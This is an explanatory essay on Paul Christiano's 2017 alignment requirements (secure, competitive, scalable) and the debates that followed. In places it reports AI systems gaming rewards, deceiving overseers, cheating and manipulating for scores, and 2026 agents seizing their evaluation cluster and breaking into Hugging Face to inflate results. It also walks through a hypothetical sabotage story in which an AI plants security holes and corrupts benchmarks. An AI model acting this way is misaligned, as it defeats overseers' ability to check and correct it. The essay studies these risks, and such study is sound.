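# Christiano's "Directions and desiderata for AI alignment": the secure, competitive and scalable requirements

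## The 2017 post and the research it proposed

*Directions and desiderata for AI alignment* is a blog post that the AI researcher Paul Christiano published on 6 February 2017. AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that try to do what the people they work for want. Christiano picked out three research directions he considered promising: making systems behave acceptably in the worst case, training them on objectives that capture what people intend, and making them more capable than humans while preserving human preferences. He required a solution to be secure, competitive and scalable. He expected most research programs to fail these requirements, and if nobody could meet them, he wanted to understand exactly why. He claimed no novelty for the ideas, only for collecting them in one place. In January 2019 the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers, republished the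 post to open the fourth part of a series on iterated amplification, Christiano's proposal for training strong AI systems with the help of weaker ones.

Christiano's terminology was changing at the time. He had used "control" for roughly what he now calls alignment, as in *Paul Christiano's AI control blog*, a short description from February 2016 that presented his site as speculation about safe, efficient AI, and in an earlier list titled *Research directions in AI control*. In November 2016 he wrote a post to sort out the terms, *AI "safety" vs "control" vs "alignment"*. He settled on "alignment" in 2017, after Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) suggested it in an email thread. "AI control" now usually means monitoring and restricting a system that may well have aims of its own, so the older usage can mislead readers today.

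Christiano defines alignment fairly narrowly. In 2018 he wrote that an AI is aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants. If an assistant tries to get the fruit someone wants but buys apples when they prefer oranges, it has made a mistake but is still aligned. More knowledge would make the assistant better at its job without making it more aligned.

### The benchmark and its aligned analog

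Christiano's *Scalable AI control*, a set of slides from January 2017, shows the idea behind the post most clearly. He starts from a "benchmark AI", meaning whatever system actually works, aligned or not. The task is to build an "aligned analog" from the same ingredients, such as the learning algorithm. Christiano wanted the analog to be aligned and nearly as efficient as the benchmark, and to remain so as the ingredients improve. He also noted that every possible AI poses a different problem. The goal is therefore more a general method for making aligned versions of AIs, including ones nobody has designed yet, than a particular safe AI.

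Christiano's worked example was model-free reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn reward, without building a model of its surroundings. Such an agent needs a reward function, a rule that scores what it does, and producing a good one is the hard part. Christiano sketched the solution in a few lines of code that import reinforcement learning from a module named "capabilities" and define a function, "hopefully_aligned_agent", which takes an expert as its input. Because the agent uses reinforcement learning as an imported component, improvements to that component should improve the agent too.

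The procedure inside the function runs in rounds:

1. An expert trains a weak agent, by demonstrating the task, by giving feedback, or by letting the agent infer the goal from the expert's behaviour.
2. The expert and the agent work together, and think for longer, to find better decisions than before.
3. The process repeats, with the stronger combination in the expert's role.

Christiano listed the requirements that were still unmet. The expert must be able to train the weaker agent. Learning must be robust and need few human labels. A human with an agent and extra time must outperform the agent alone, and the combination must stay aligned. These requirements are more or less the research directions he published a few weeks later.

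In March 2018 Christiano described one unaligned benchmark in much more detail. It borrows from AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go. A policy network proposes actions, a value function estimates how promising a situation is, and a search through possible futures improves both. A generative model predicts what the system will observe after a series of actions. Humans score the most promising series of actions along with the predicted observations, and a reward function learns to predict those scores. Christiano thought this system could plausibly outcompete humans if its networks were very powerful.

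He also thought it was unsafe. The human scores depend on how things look through the system's sensors, and it is generally easier to make the sensors show something pleasant than to make the world pleasant. Since the machine searches for whatever scores highest, it would in effect be searching for deceptions that its overseers can't detect. A great many possible networks would also score well in training while encoding the wrong goals, and those networks could behave very badly in new situations. Christiano thought his own research had "a chance" of producing a version that is nearly as good as this benchmark and does nothing terrible.

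### Reliability and robustness

Machine learning normally tunes a model to do well on its training distribution, the range of cases it is trained on. The model can still behave arbitrarily badly outside that range, or in a small part of it where failures barely affect the average score.

Christiano thought this would matter more as AI spread. Deploying a system changes its environment, often in ways that developers can't simulate beforehand. One case is the "treacherous turn", in which a system behaves well only until it is strong enough to stop doing so. Deployed systems also share the same world, so a change in conditions that breaks one of them may break many at once. If they run important parts of society by then, the result could be a catastrophe.

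Christiano listed three methods that could plausibly scale. In adversarial training, developers search for inputs that provoke bad behaviour and train the model on them, hoping that eventually no catastrophic inputs remain. It was unknown how far this could go. In ensembling, developers train several models and are confident that at least some will generalise properly. If they can verify that all the models give the same answer, that answer should be right. However, the system must often abstain on unfamiliar cases. Running many models also takes more computation than running one, which is presumably why Christiano expected a competitive version to represent the ensemble implicitly. The third method, learning the right model, means understanding a model's structure well enough to be sure how it will generalise, for example because it mirrors the process that generated the data. Christiano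 identified this with MIRI's approach and thought it almost hopeless to expect a solution that met his requirements.

Christiano later revised this list, dropping ensembling and adding interpretability (working out what goes on inside a network) and verification (proving that a network has some property). He still left out learning the right model, which he considered a long shot. It isn't clear that the revised list is sufficient. One commenter on the 2019 republication could not see how solving every problem then under study in adversarial training, interpretability and verification would make an agent trained by iterated amplification robust. Christiano had written that the problem "looks really hard", and that most machine-learning researchers were working on performance instead.

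There is still a gap between how AI systems usually behave and how they behave in the worst case. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, originally a document for colleagues at Anthropic, evhub (2025) judged most current language models to be pretty well aligned but remained very worried about future ones. According to 80,000 Hours' *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), AI agents that OpenAI was testing in 2026 took over the computing cluster that ran their evaluation, and Christiano likened the episode to most of the course of an AI takeover attempt.

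### Oversight and reward learning

A reliable system can still pursue the wrong goal. Some goals are easy to write down as an objective. Christiano's example was an autonomous corporation that maximises profit. Developers could already state that objective in 2017, although they could train only very weak agents on it. Other goals, such as maintaining law and order or helping people understand their own values, are vague or take decades to play out, and a clever agent can game any simple proxy for them. Christiano feared that if AI became very good at pursuing the first kind of goal but not the second, people could end up in a sophisticated world that runs on values alien to them.

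Christiano proposed reward learning, in which the system learns its objective from people because nobody can write it by hand. One main method was inverse reinforcement learning, where the system observes a person's behaviour, infers what they are trying to achieve, and adopts that as its objective. The other was learning from human feedback, where the system asks people which behaviours or outcomes they prefer and optimises for their answers. Participants at a workshop in Asilomar that winter discussed the same options. Krakovna (2017), in *Highlights from Asilomar workshop on Beneficial AI*, associated Stuart Russell with teaching by demonstration, Owain Evans with correcting for people's inconsistent behaviour, and Christiano with semi-supervised learning, which learns from a small number of human labels and a lot of unlabelled data.

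Christiano considered both methods closer to working than anything on his robustness list, but he thought neither was secure, competitive or scalable. Inverse reinforcement learning needs a prior assumption about what people might want and a model of how their behaviour reflects it. The existing versions either worked only in very restricted settings or assumed such a simple model of human rationality that the learner tried to copy the person exactly. They also couldn't learn from what people say, which provides much of the best evidence about human preferences.

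Feedback is expensive, so the system must learn from little of it, and getting people to state their preferences accurately is harder than it sounds. Both feedback and imitation can fail when the quality of a work depends on how it was made. For example, a judge who sees only a finished painting may not notice that it is derivative, even though in the long run the judge would rather have an AI that paints something new.

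This direction has come furthest of the three. Christiano mentioned in the post that he was working on a project in the area. It was very likely the one he published later in 2017 with Jan Leike and others, *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*. Krakovna notes in the reading list *Introductory Resources on AI Safety Research* (2016, with later additions) that people in that work compare pairs of short stretches of an agent's behaviour. The agenda *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) then framed the whole alignment problem as getting agents to act on their users' intentions. By autumn 2026 the 2017 paper was first among the readings for Aaron Roth's graduate course *Mathematical Foundations of AI Alignment*.

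The gaming that Christiano worried about now happens too. According to 80,000 Hours' summary of his November 2026 lectures, he argued that current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise the cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly.

### Deliberation and amplification

Both kinds of reward learning treat human judgment as the gold standard, so they stop working where people can't judge reliably. Christiano gave the example of city planning. Developers can see how to train a system to plan cities about as well as people do, by having people reward the plans that sound good. But if the system is meant to plan cities much better than any human, people can't tell which of its plans is best by reading them, and the obvious alternative is to spend billions of dollars trying them out.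 A system that keeps optimising for how good its plans sound will get better at impressing people, but not necessarily at planning cities.

Christiano objected to the option of treating superhuman AI as too dangerous to build. He argued that this would give up a great deal of value, and that the restraint would last only as long as everyone with access to AI agreed to it.

Christiano listed three approaches, one of which he described as close to a blend of the other two. The hard mode of inverse reinforcement learning tries to recover what people really want, rather than what they would do, and then uses superhuman intelligence to satisfy it. This is far more ambitious than the usual version and would be difficult even if all the statistical problems were solved. The blended approach applies inverse reinforcement learning to thinking instead of acting. The system studies the mental steps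 a person takes while deliberating and works out what the person would conclude with more time or better tools.

Christiano went on to develop an approach called iterated amplification. A group of people can be smarter than one person, and a group of AI systems may likewise be smarter than any one of them. In iterated amplification, the group acts as the expert that trains the next system, copies of that system form a new group, and the process repeats. In the city example, a human planner might give separate questions about traffic, drainage and housing costs to several copies of a modest AI assistant, then combine their answers into a judgment the planner couldn't have reached alone. The next assistant learns to produce that judgment directly, and the planner then works with copies of this better assistant.

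The approach depends on two questions that Christiano left open. The first is whether the group pursues the same preferences as its members or whether something gets lost when they combine their work. The second is whether the group is enough of an improvement to justify the overhead of coordinating it. He called it "completely unclear" how hard the problem was and said that almost no one was working on it. He thought it might be easier to begin with groups of humans than with AI systems, and pointed to Ought, a non-profit that had set out to do roughly that.

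The field is now usually called scalable oversight and has its own organisations, including Resolution, where Geoffrey Irving is chief scientist. Its prospects are disputed. In an August 2026 debate written up in *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026), Eliezer Yudkowsky said that current human institutions are not capable of aligning superintelligent systems, and Irving signalled strong disagreement.

Christiano has become rather pessimistic. Patel (2026), in the interview *Paul Christiano*, reports him as thinking that no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control, and that the hope is for AI systems to work out the solution themselves. That would again raise the city-planning problem, in a more severe version, because people would have to judge alignment research that they could not have done.

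### The three requirements

Christiano wanted work in all of these directions to aim for solutions that are:

- secure: they work acceptably even when an adversary influences the system's environment;
- competitive: they cost little in money, time, performance or design freedom compared with building unaligned AI;
- scalable: they keep working as well when the underlying learning system becomes much more powerful.

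## Secure and scalable: working against adversaries and in stronger systems

In *Directions and desiderata for AI alignment*, Christiano asked for methods that would hold up in "the least convenient world", where nature behaves like an adversary. Developers usually learn that software works by trying it, but that isn't enough once somebody looks for inputs that make it fail. Christiano thought relying on such trials was a bad way to do alignment research, whether or not it was a good way to build AI.

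Christiano hoped that a system would never respond to a bad input by actively trying to hurt people, at least as long as they keep physical control of the hardware and the training process. If a thief takes the computers and retrains the system to attack its former owners, the requirement no longer applies. He also didn't ask for good performance against adversaries, because no system performs well on every input. For example, an attacker who controls what a diagnostic system sees can always get it to misdiagnose someone.

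In the discussion under his 2021 essay *My research methodology*, Christiano explained why we might expect to guarantee the second thing even though the first is hopeless. He called an AI "egregiously misaligned" if it strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. He compared this to unzipping a malicious file and finding that the computer now records every keystroke and sends it to a remote server. A well-written program shouldn't do that on any file, however compression turns out to work. He thought it was reasonable to try to avoid egregious misalignment even in the worst case because few failures are so clearly different from what developers want.

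One commenter said it was misleading for Christiano to describe such misalignment as "extreme and somewhat strange", because simple training schemes lead to it by default and nobody can yet write code that avoids it. Christiano changed the wording but kept his view, and he agreed that insecure software is also the default in some sense. The analogy with software security explains why the goal makes sense, but it isn't evidence that anyone is close to reaching it.

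### Why testing is not enough

Christiano gave three reasons for holding research to this standard. One is that researchers facing an uncertain future can easily decide that a method will probably work out, and turn out to be too optimistic. That mistake is harder to make when they have to give an actual argument for why the method works. Another reason is the speed of change. People are used to technology that changes slowly enough for them to build something, watch it fail and fix it, but Christiano thought it quite likely that powerful AI would arrive during or after a period of acceleration.

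He also pointed out that the world contains real adversaries. Insecure software is tolerable when machines handle modest sums under human supervision, but much less so when they are mainly responsible for enforcing the law. He worried less about human attackers than about a future in which an attack takes only money, which attackers can earn through earlier attacks. And if almost all software relies on insecure machine learning, writing any secure software becomes hard.

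Tests show how a system behaves on the inputs the testers chose, and an adversary will choose others. A deceptive system that can tell a test from real use also has a reason to behave well only in the test. A system may also interfere with the test itself, as OpenAI's agents did in 2026 when they took over the cluster running their evaluation.

By 2021 Christiano had turned the demand for argument into a routine. He would propose a training method, then try to think of a plausible story in which it produced an egregiously misaligned system. If he found one, he looked for a better method. For example, suppose developers train an AI on human ratings and ask it to design a new computing cluster. The AI chooses configuration files with security holes that no human understands, and sends an innocent-looking email that enlists an outside attacker. The attacker corrupts the benchmarks that measure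 the cluster's performance, so the human raters see excellent results. Christiano didn't know whether or when something like this would happen, but he kept looking for a better method because the story contradicted nothing he knew about the world.

Sometimes the story fails instead. In one story, an AI learned to predict the world by simulating it at the level of atoms, which is impossible because the computer would have to simulate itself as well. But the same problem came back in a milder version, where the AI's model was merely alien to humans.

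Wei Dai, a commenter on the essay, asked why cryptography didn't make Christiano more pessimistic, given that systems with supposed security proofs have turned out to have holes. Christiano replied that theorists could usually have described those attacks beforehand, and that the people building practical systems normally don't care enough about security. He conceded that he might become more pessimistic if he worked through concrete cases. For AI, he expected at best convincing arguments for safety, backed by some years of failed attempts to find a hole in them, rather than a proof. Before anyone deployed a system that could cause a catastrophe, he would also want extensive tests, including training runs made as bad as possible while still satisfying the assumptions of the safety argument.

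### Scalability and the omnipotence test

Learning systems improve as developers get more data, faster computers and better algorithms. An alignment technique is scalable if it keeps working as systems improve, and many techniques would not. Christiano gives the example of an agent whose reward function only approximates what people want. Such an agent is likely to fail once it becomes sophisticated enough, unless the reward function improves too.

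For example, suppose that one plan in 10,000 fails to do what people want but scores higher on the reward function than any plan that does. If an agent considers n plans at random, its chance of finding at least one of these bad plans is 1 − 0.9999^n. For a weak agent that considers 100 plans, that is about 1%. A stronger agent that considers 100,000 will find about ten on average, and the chance that it finds none is less than 1 in 20,000. Because it picks the plan with the highest score, it will almost always pick a bad one, even though nobody has tampered with the reward function.

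To get the risk back down to 1%, the developers would have to reduce the share of plans that fool the reward function to about one in 10 million, because a search a thousand times larger needs a reward function a thousand times more reliable. Tests on the weak agent wouldn't give them much warning, since they could run it fifty times and still have a 60% chance of never seeing the problem. Training pushes real agents towards high scores, so they would probably find the flaws sooner than a random search would.

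Christiano concluded that scalability probably rules out any approach based on hand-written reward functions. He expected it also to rule out inverse reinforcement learning that relies on a detailed prior over human values written by researchers. He didn't explain why, but the difficulty is presumably similar, since any mistakes in the prior would remain as the system got better at acting on them. He still hoped that someone would eventually find a scalable version of inverse reinforcement learning.

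His reasons for wanting scalability resemble his reasons for wanting security. Developers can easily be too optimistic about when a non-scalable method will break. In the example above, they would need to know how often plans fool the reward function and how many plans the next agent will consider. If AI systems automate much of AI research, capabilities may also change too quickly for people to replace one method with another. A method that doesn't scale also needs continuing research to keep up, which makes aligned systems more expensive to build.

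Christiano referred readers to a "more colorful" version of the requirement by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI. In *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, Yudkowsky asks developers to imagine that their AI suddenly knows every fact and can bring about any outcome it chooses. If it would then do something catastrophic, they should treat that as a bug, however unlikely the scenario. If NASA engineers found that an alignment of four planets would crash their code and blow up a rocket, they would conclude that the program was handling some more general case wrongly, even if the next such alignment was a century away.

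A pause button works only if programmers notice a jump in the AI's abilities in time to press it, so Yudkowsky would rather have the AI detect unvetted new abilities and pause by itself. He also prefers an AI that sticks to kinds of plans its users have approved over one that avoids a list of forbidden plans, because the first won't use newly available options until someone approves them. He would still consider putting the hardware in a Faraday cage to block radio signals, but only as a second line of defence.

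The test is harsher than Christiano's requirement in that Yudkowsky imagines a sudden and total jump in power, whereas Christiano was extrapolating improvements in learning. It is more lenient in that a system can pass by failing safely, for instance by suspending itself. A system that shut down every time it became more capable would pass, but it would be useless by Christiano's standard.

The sudden jump was the controversial part. In the discussion under Arbital's *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, an objector who was apparently Christiano asked whether a system with many parts had to stay safe even if one part became omniscient and the others didn't. He thought this would be nice to have but ambitious. He didn't expect large gaps in power to open up without the AI systems that were designing new ones noticing, and he thought people could say fairly precisely how large a gap was tolerable.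 Another participant replied that the system should watch for one part getting too far ahead and then limit that part or suspend itself, and asked what would keep the system safe otherwise.

The disagreement matters for iterated amplification. If the new system becomes much more capable than its overseers in a single round, they may no longer be able to judge it. The method therefore needs either small gains in capability each round or a reliable way to detect large ones.

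### Whether to wait for more computing power

Christiano argued that people who expect alignment to become easier once researchers have more computing power should be able to do it now, or at least explain how the extra computing will help. He added that a precise enough explanation would itself be a scalable alignment proposal, though perhaps one that requires ongoing human effort.

The first half of this is too strong, since many procedures are easy to describe but need far too many resources to run. The demand for an explanation is more reasonable, especially when computing is supposed to solve the problem directly. Someone who plans to have a thousand AI assistants check every important decision can write down today what the assistants will check and who will check the assistants.

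It is less convincing when the benefit comes from observation. An engineer can be confident that a wind tunnel will help her choose a wing before she knows which is best. Observing stronger models may likewise show which failures occur in practice. Christiano accepted something close to this in *My research methodology*. He wrote that theory might show that an aligned system costs only a bounded amount more to train, but that researchers would have to measure whether it was 1.01 or 101 times as expensive. He also saw a reasonable chance that experiments would reveal facts that made alignment easier.

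He nevertheless thought that researchers could learn a lot before strong models existed. If a technique failed on a model that uses simple reasoning, such as logical deduction from a few axioms, he doubted it would work on a messier one. A larger model is more likely to contain some part that people can understand, but they are less likely to be able to understand all of it.

"Wait and experiment" is also a plan, and it depends on failures showing up in experiments and on there being time to fix them. Christiano's more recent hope that AI systems will work out the solution themselves is a plan too. By his 2017 standard, anyone relying on it should be able to explain now how people would check the systems' answer.

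### Aiming for something that may be impossible

Christiano admitted that his requirements might be impossible to meet, and gave two reasons for trying anyway. He saw no fundamental obstruction, so he thought there was a significant probability that the requirements, or slightly weaker ones, were feasible. If there was an obstruction, understanding it in detail would let researchers concentrate on the hard part and help society build institutions to cope with imperfectly aligned AI.

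In 2021 Christiano estimated a 25–50% chance of finding a strategy that seemed to work, with no plausible story of how it would lead to egregious misalignment. Part of his optimism came from theoretical computer science and mathematics, where he thought people surprisingly often either solve a problem or get a clear picture of why they can't. Even work on P versus NP, which was unsolved when he wrote, had produced results that explain why it is so hard. He thought worst-case alignment resembled a theory problem more than practical alignment did.

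Christiano acknowledged that this is a very imprecise theory problem. Nobody can write down a complete story about the world the way a computer scientist can write down the exact graph on which an algorithm runs slowly. His best precedent was early cryptography. Before researchers had exact definitions of security, they told informal stories about how someone might learn a secret.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith sets a lower bar in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* He doesn't require "safety at all scales", the ability to continue safely to ever more superintelligent systems. He also accepts ways of getting the benefits of superintelligent AI without building superintelligent agents.

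The most direct objection is the only comment under the 2019 republication of Christiano's post. Rohin Shah, then a PhD student at Berkeley, almost certainly wrote it, and his *Alignment Newsletter* covered the post that week. Shah thought the requirements were very difficult to satisfy and not strictly necessary for a good outcome. He argued that even if they are impossible to satisfy, it may be very hard to find that out. Researchers might spend years looking for a system they can know to be robust without finding either one or a fundamental obstruction. If ordinary systems turned out to be robust enough never to fail catastrophically, most of that work would have been useless.

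Shah noticed that his objection amounted to pessimism about conceptual thinking, which seemed to him the main way to find a fundamental obstruction. This made him believe the objection less, because he could think of a few cases, though not many, where conceptual thinking had been very important.

The value of this research depends heavily on how well things would go without it. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (August 2019), Shah guessed very roughly that there was a 90% chance that advanced AI would not cause human extinction by working against people, even without extra effort from people focused on the long-term future. Years spent on an unreachable standard look like a substantial waste to someone that optimistic, but they are much easier to justify for someone who expects the ordinary approach to fail.

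Christiano didn't reply under the post, but *My research methodology* answers part of the objection without mentioning it. There he called feasibility one of his biggest concerns. He guessed there was a 50% chance that no big theoretical insights were coming, in which case only empirical work would matter, so he wanted theory and experiments to proceed in parallel. He also thought theory could move quickly, because it often takes less time to think of one way a method could fail than to find out how it behaves in practice.

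Shah wrote that he was "super on board" with this version at a high level, but he asked how Christiano could tell that a failure story was serious enough to require a new method. Around 2016, people had raised one such problem for iterated amplification, asking how a group could train a translation system if its members knew only one of the two languages. Christiano remembered discussing the example at about that time. Until mid-2017 he thought it plausible that something like amplification would work without too many big changes, but by early 2018 he had decided that it needed new fundamental ingredients. Some of the delay came from his spending much of that time on applied work. Even in 2021, he didn't think anyone had written up a very clean argument that the original approach couldn't work.

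That history gives Shah's worry some support. A specific difficulty, known early, took a year or two to change the mind of the person best placed to judge it, and it still wasn't a proof of impossibility. Nearly ten years after the 2017 post, researchers have neither found a method that clearly meets the requirements nor shown that none exists. It is still unclear whether ordinary systems will be robust enough, and their record so far may not settle the question. Christiano has argued that companies can probably build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so they may not have to solve it until it is too late.

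## Competitive: what alignment may cost, and why Christiano wanted the cost near zero

Christiano argues in *Directions and desiderata for AI alignment* that people can easily avoid building an unsafe AI system by building a spreadsheet instead, so what matters is how much they have to give up. Ideally, aligned systems would be as efficient and capable as his benchmark AI, which represents the best AI that anyone could build by any means.

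A competitive alignment method shouldn't require extra engineering for each new domain. A company that moves from logistics to drug design shouldn't have to write another set of safety rules by hand. The method shouldn't need much more data or computation either. If a developer runs ten models and compares their answers, each decision takes about ten times as much computation. It also shouldn't stop developers from using techniques that work. A method that is only safe for systems without long-term memory would put developers at a serious disadvantage if memory turned out to be important.

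Christiano also gave a more precise test. He would consider a strategy a success if its extra costs were sublinear, meaning that the share of resources spent on alignment research and on running the safeguards falls towards zero as AI systems become more powerful. Suppose that aligning a system takes the square root of the total resources. That is 10 units out of 100 (10%), 100 out of 10,000 (1%), and 1,000 out of 1,000,000 (0.1%). The method passes because the share keeps shrinking, even though the amount grows. A method with a flat 10% overhead fails because its share never shrinks, and at 1,000,000 units it takes 100,000.

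Because the test is about the long run, it can give odd results for a system of any particular size. If alignment uses nine times the square root of the total resources, it passes, even though it takes 90 of the first 100 units and its share doesn't fall to 10% until the total reaches 8,100. A flat overhead of 0.1% fails, although hardly any developer would object to it. The informal version is more useful for someone deciding what to build this year.

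### The alignment tax

Researchers often use the term "alignment tax" for the disadvantages of building an aligned system instead of an unaligned one. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* includes extra money, developer time and computing, as well as lost performance. According to Wiktionary's *alignment tax*, the term first appeared in a talk that Christiano gave in August 2019, and he credited the idea to Yudkowsky. If the tax were zero, nobody would have a reason to deploy an unaligned system. If it were as high as possible, an aligned system would be useless, and people would have to choose between unaligned AI and no AI.

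*Current work in AI alignment* (Christiano, 2020), the published version of the talk, treats two ways of dealing with the tax as separate lines of work. One is to get people to accept it. The EA Forum's examples are persuading individual developers and helping groups to coordinate. The other is to reduce it, either by improving algorithms that are already easy to align or by finding ways to align the algorithms that developers already want to use. If a company will accept a 5% loss of performance but alignment causes a 20% loss, campaigners can try to raise the first number while researchers try to lower the second.

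The tax covers alignment but not competence, as a newsletter summary pointed out under *AI alignment landscape*, the post in which Christiano shared his slides. Teaching a well-meaning assistant to buy the right fruit therefore counts as ordinary development, not as part of the tax.

### Performance, cost and date

*Three kinds of competitiveness* (Kokotajlo, 2020) separated performance, cost and date, because a single figure for the tax can hide the part that decides who wins. A system is performance-competitive if it does the relevant tasks about as well as its rivals, cost-competitive if it is no more expensive to build and run, and date-competitive if developers can create it not much later than its rivals.

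In a scenario that Kokotajlo called FOOM, the outcome depends on which project finishes first. One lab's AI reaches a level at which it improves very rapidly, and whoever controls it gains a decisive advantage. A project that builds a system twice as capable at half the price still loses if it takes 100 days longer.

In Final Conflict, performance matters most. Several factions scheme against each other for almost a decade, and the one with the best AI advisers gradually gets the upper hand, even if its advisers are expensive. Cost matters most in Gradual Economic Takeover, where billions of AI agents come to dominate the economy over several decades. Even there, the most successful designs are those that best combine low cost with high performance, and Kokotajlo had no scenario in which cost alone is decisive.

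The same method can therefore do well in one future and badly in another. Kokotajlo's tentative view was that iterated amplification was fairly date-competitive but weaker on cost and performance. Those weaknesses might be acceptable in FOOM, where a system only has to be good enough to start the rapid improvement. The leading project could also probably attract enough investment to cover the extra cost. The weaknesses would be a bigger problem in an economy where cheaper rivals have decades to take over.

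Christiano's sublinear test doesn't measure delay, so a method that costs almost nothing to run but takes three more years to invent can pass it and still arrive too late.

### Keeping researchers honest

Christiano gave two arguments for competitiveness. One is about research and resembles his case for security and scalability. If a method forbids developers from using some technique, researchers can tell immediately that the method isn't competitive in general, but how uncompetitive it is depends on how useful the technique will become, which is hard to predict. Researchers who guess are likely to be too optimistic, so he wanted them to look for methods without any such restriction.

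Suppose that in February 2017, when Christiano published the post, someone had found an alignment method that worked only for recurrent neural networks. These were then the usual choice for processing language, so the restriction would have seemed to put developers at little disadvantage. Four months later, researchers at Google introduced the transformer, which soon replaced recurrent networks in most language systems. A developer who kept using the method would have missed most of the progress that followed.

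Christiano also wanted methods to work across a very wide range of techniques. He thought a method that works in all the situations researchers can foresee is more likely to work in those they can't.

This argument is a good reason to make competitiveness a research target, but it doesn't settle what a company should deploy. If the only available safeguard makes a dangerous model 30% slower, the company should still use it. The argument is also weaker when people can measure a safeguard's drawbacks. An engineer who has timed the slower model knows how large the slowdown is, though that measurement may not apply to a much larger model.

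### Keeping coordination easy

Christiano also argued that if aligned AI costs more, developers have to choose between efficiency and reliable control. By default, the most efficient systems then come from whoever will accept the largest risk of catastrophe. A careful developer can't solve this alone. Governments could require everyone to invest in alignment, but Christiano thought such rules would be hard to enforce within one country and harder internationally, because a country that held back its own AI industry would risk falling behind a less careful one. The more alignment costs, the harder it is to get everyone to invest in it.

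The argument assumes that falling behind matters. In a 2018 interview, Christiano said that if everyone's property were really secure, cautious people could keep what they had and take things slowly. But most resources are still unclaimed, and whoever develops technology faster tends to get more of them. He called competitive pressure, in some sense, the only reason there was a problem, then qualified this by saying that most people want nicer things next year even if nobody is racing them. He guessed that without the competition the problem might be a third as large.

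A simple model shows why it matters whether the cost of alignment shrinks as a share of a developer's resources. Two developers each start with 100 units and double their resources every year, but the careful one spends some on alignment before each doubling. If it spends a flat 10%, it has only about 12% as much as its rival after twenty years, and the gap keeps growing. If it spends the square root of its resources, it also spends 10% in the first year, but after twenty years it has about 68% as much as its rival and stays near that level.

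This doesn't mean the cost has to be zero. Christiano conceded that society will be able and willing to accept some cost for alignment, and he wanted researchers to make the remaining coordination problem as easy as possible. The model also leaves out accidents, laws and customers, all of which could hurt the careless developer.

Competition can even reward companies for being careful. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that Anthropic, the AI company he runs, asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. He wrote that once a few recruits do this, the other companies almost always become much more interested in that practice. He called this a "Race to the Top", but agreed that the race to the bottom is also very real. When a practice helps with recruitment, that benefit offsets some of its cost. But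 this works best for practices that outsiders can see and value, and it may not help much with an expensive change deep inside a training process.

### Rivals that cut corners

Kokotajlo objected that even if aligning an AI did not make it less efficient, some unaligned systems would have an advantage because they will act unethically in ways that aligned ones won't. His objection came from an older worry that in extremely competitive economies, efficient machines gradually replace everything people value for its own sake, such as art and leisure. If that worry is right, he asked, shouldn't we be pessimistic about any plan in which aligned AI has to compete with unaligned AI?

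His own reply was that the gains from such sacrifices may be small, in which case they would matter only under extremely intense competition over cost and performance. Small advantages also take time to decide a competition. A race against the clock would leave less time for this, but also less time to align anything. Kokotajlo suggested that the best hope might be a moderate race.

Part of the disadvantage may also be temporary. An aligned system tries to do what people want, and people might want it to gain resources first and spend them on art and leisure later. But people may never want it to use fraud or threats, which would leave it at a disadvantage against rivals that do. Better alignment research can't remove that disadvantage, so removing it would take law enforcement or some other limit on what rivals can do.

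### Whether a race would defeat any technical fix

Gabriel Alfour, of the AI company Conjecture, raised a more general objection in a written debate with Christiano in December 2022. He was pessimistic because companies were in a race to the bottom, alignment was hard in ways that people are bad at dealing with, and the race left little time to get better at it.

Christiano asked whether Alfour expected companies to spend too little on alignment or to refuse to slow down. He himself expected alignment to get 5–50% of total investment, depending on how severe the risks looked. If the risks looked significant but subtle, he expected 3–6 months of delay. In his median pessimistic case he expected one or two years of delay, and he thought longer delays would be hard for political and institutional reasons.

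Alfour expected 1–5%, but he was more worried about what the money would buy. Funders can't easily tell good alignment work from bad, and outsiders struggle to tell spending on alignment from spending on public relations. This is a serious problem for any plan that relies on companies paying the tax, because a company could spend 30% of its budget and still have an unsafe system. It is a weaker argument against cheap methods, because even companies in a race would have little reason to refuse one that clearly worked.

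The two also disagreed about what would make companies slow down. Christiano thought the leading companies would respond to tests showing that an AI takeover had a real chance of success, and to experiments in which a model behaved well until it could overpower a weak overseer. Alfour expected people to dismiss the experiments because they took place in a laboratory.

By 2026 there was some evidence for Christiano's view. AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to try to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. But the pause was prompted by a real incident rather than a laboratory experiment, so Alfour may have been right about the experiments.

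### Whether coordination is necessary anyway

Making aligned AI competitive might seem less important if the world has to coordinate anyway. Christiano now considers coordination very important. In September 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, and its Safety and Security Committee. He is also a non-voting observer on the company's board.

Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, estimated that rapid progress in AI had a 4% chance of leading to a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over the next year, and a 15% chance over the next three, though he stressed that these numbers were subjective. He didn't think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and he believed doing so would require domestic and international coordination. He also thought the leading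 developers could improve the situation a lot on their own by strengthening their safeguards, slowing down as necessary, sharing evidence about the risks and working towards common standards.

None of this means that Christiano has abandoned competitiveness. He didn't discuss the 2017 requirements in the statement, and he had already argued in 2017 that people would need global coordination if they had no competitive way to align AI, which they still don't. More competitive alignment methods would also make an agreement easier to reach and keep, because each country or company would gain less by breaking it.

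Christiano's forecast also makes delays matter more. He thought that within six months of fully automating AI research, the field could make more algorithmic progress than it had since the transformer, nearly a decade earlier. At that speed, a developer who stopped for six weeks would fall behind by about as much progress as the field used to make in two years.

Anthropic has tried slowing down before reaching that point. In November 2026 it postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the delay was mainly to secure the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, and to improve its alignment. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

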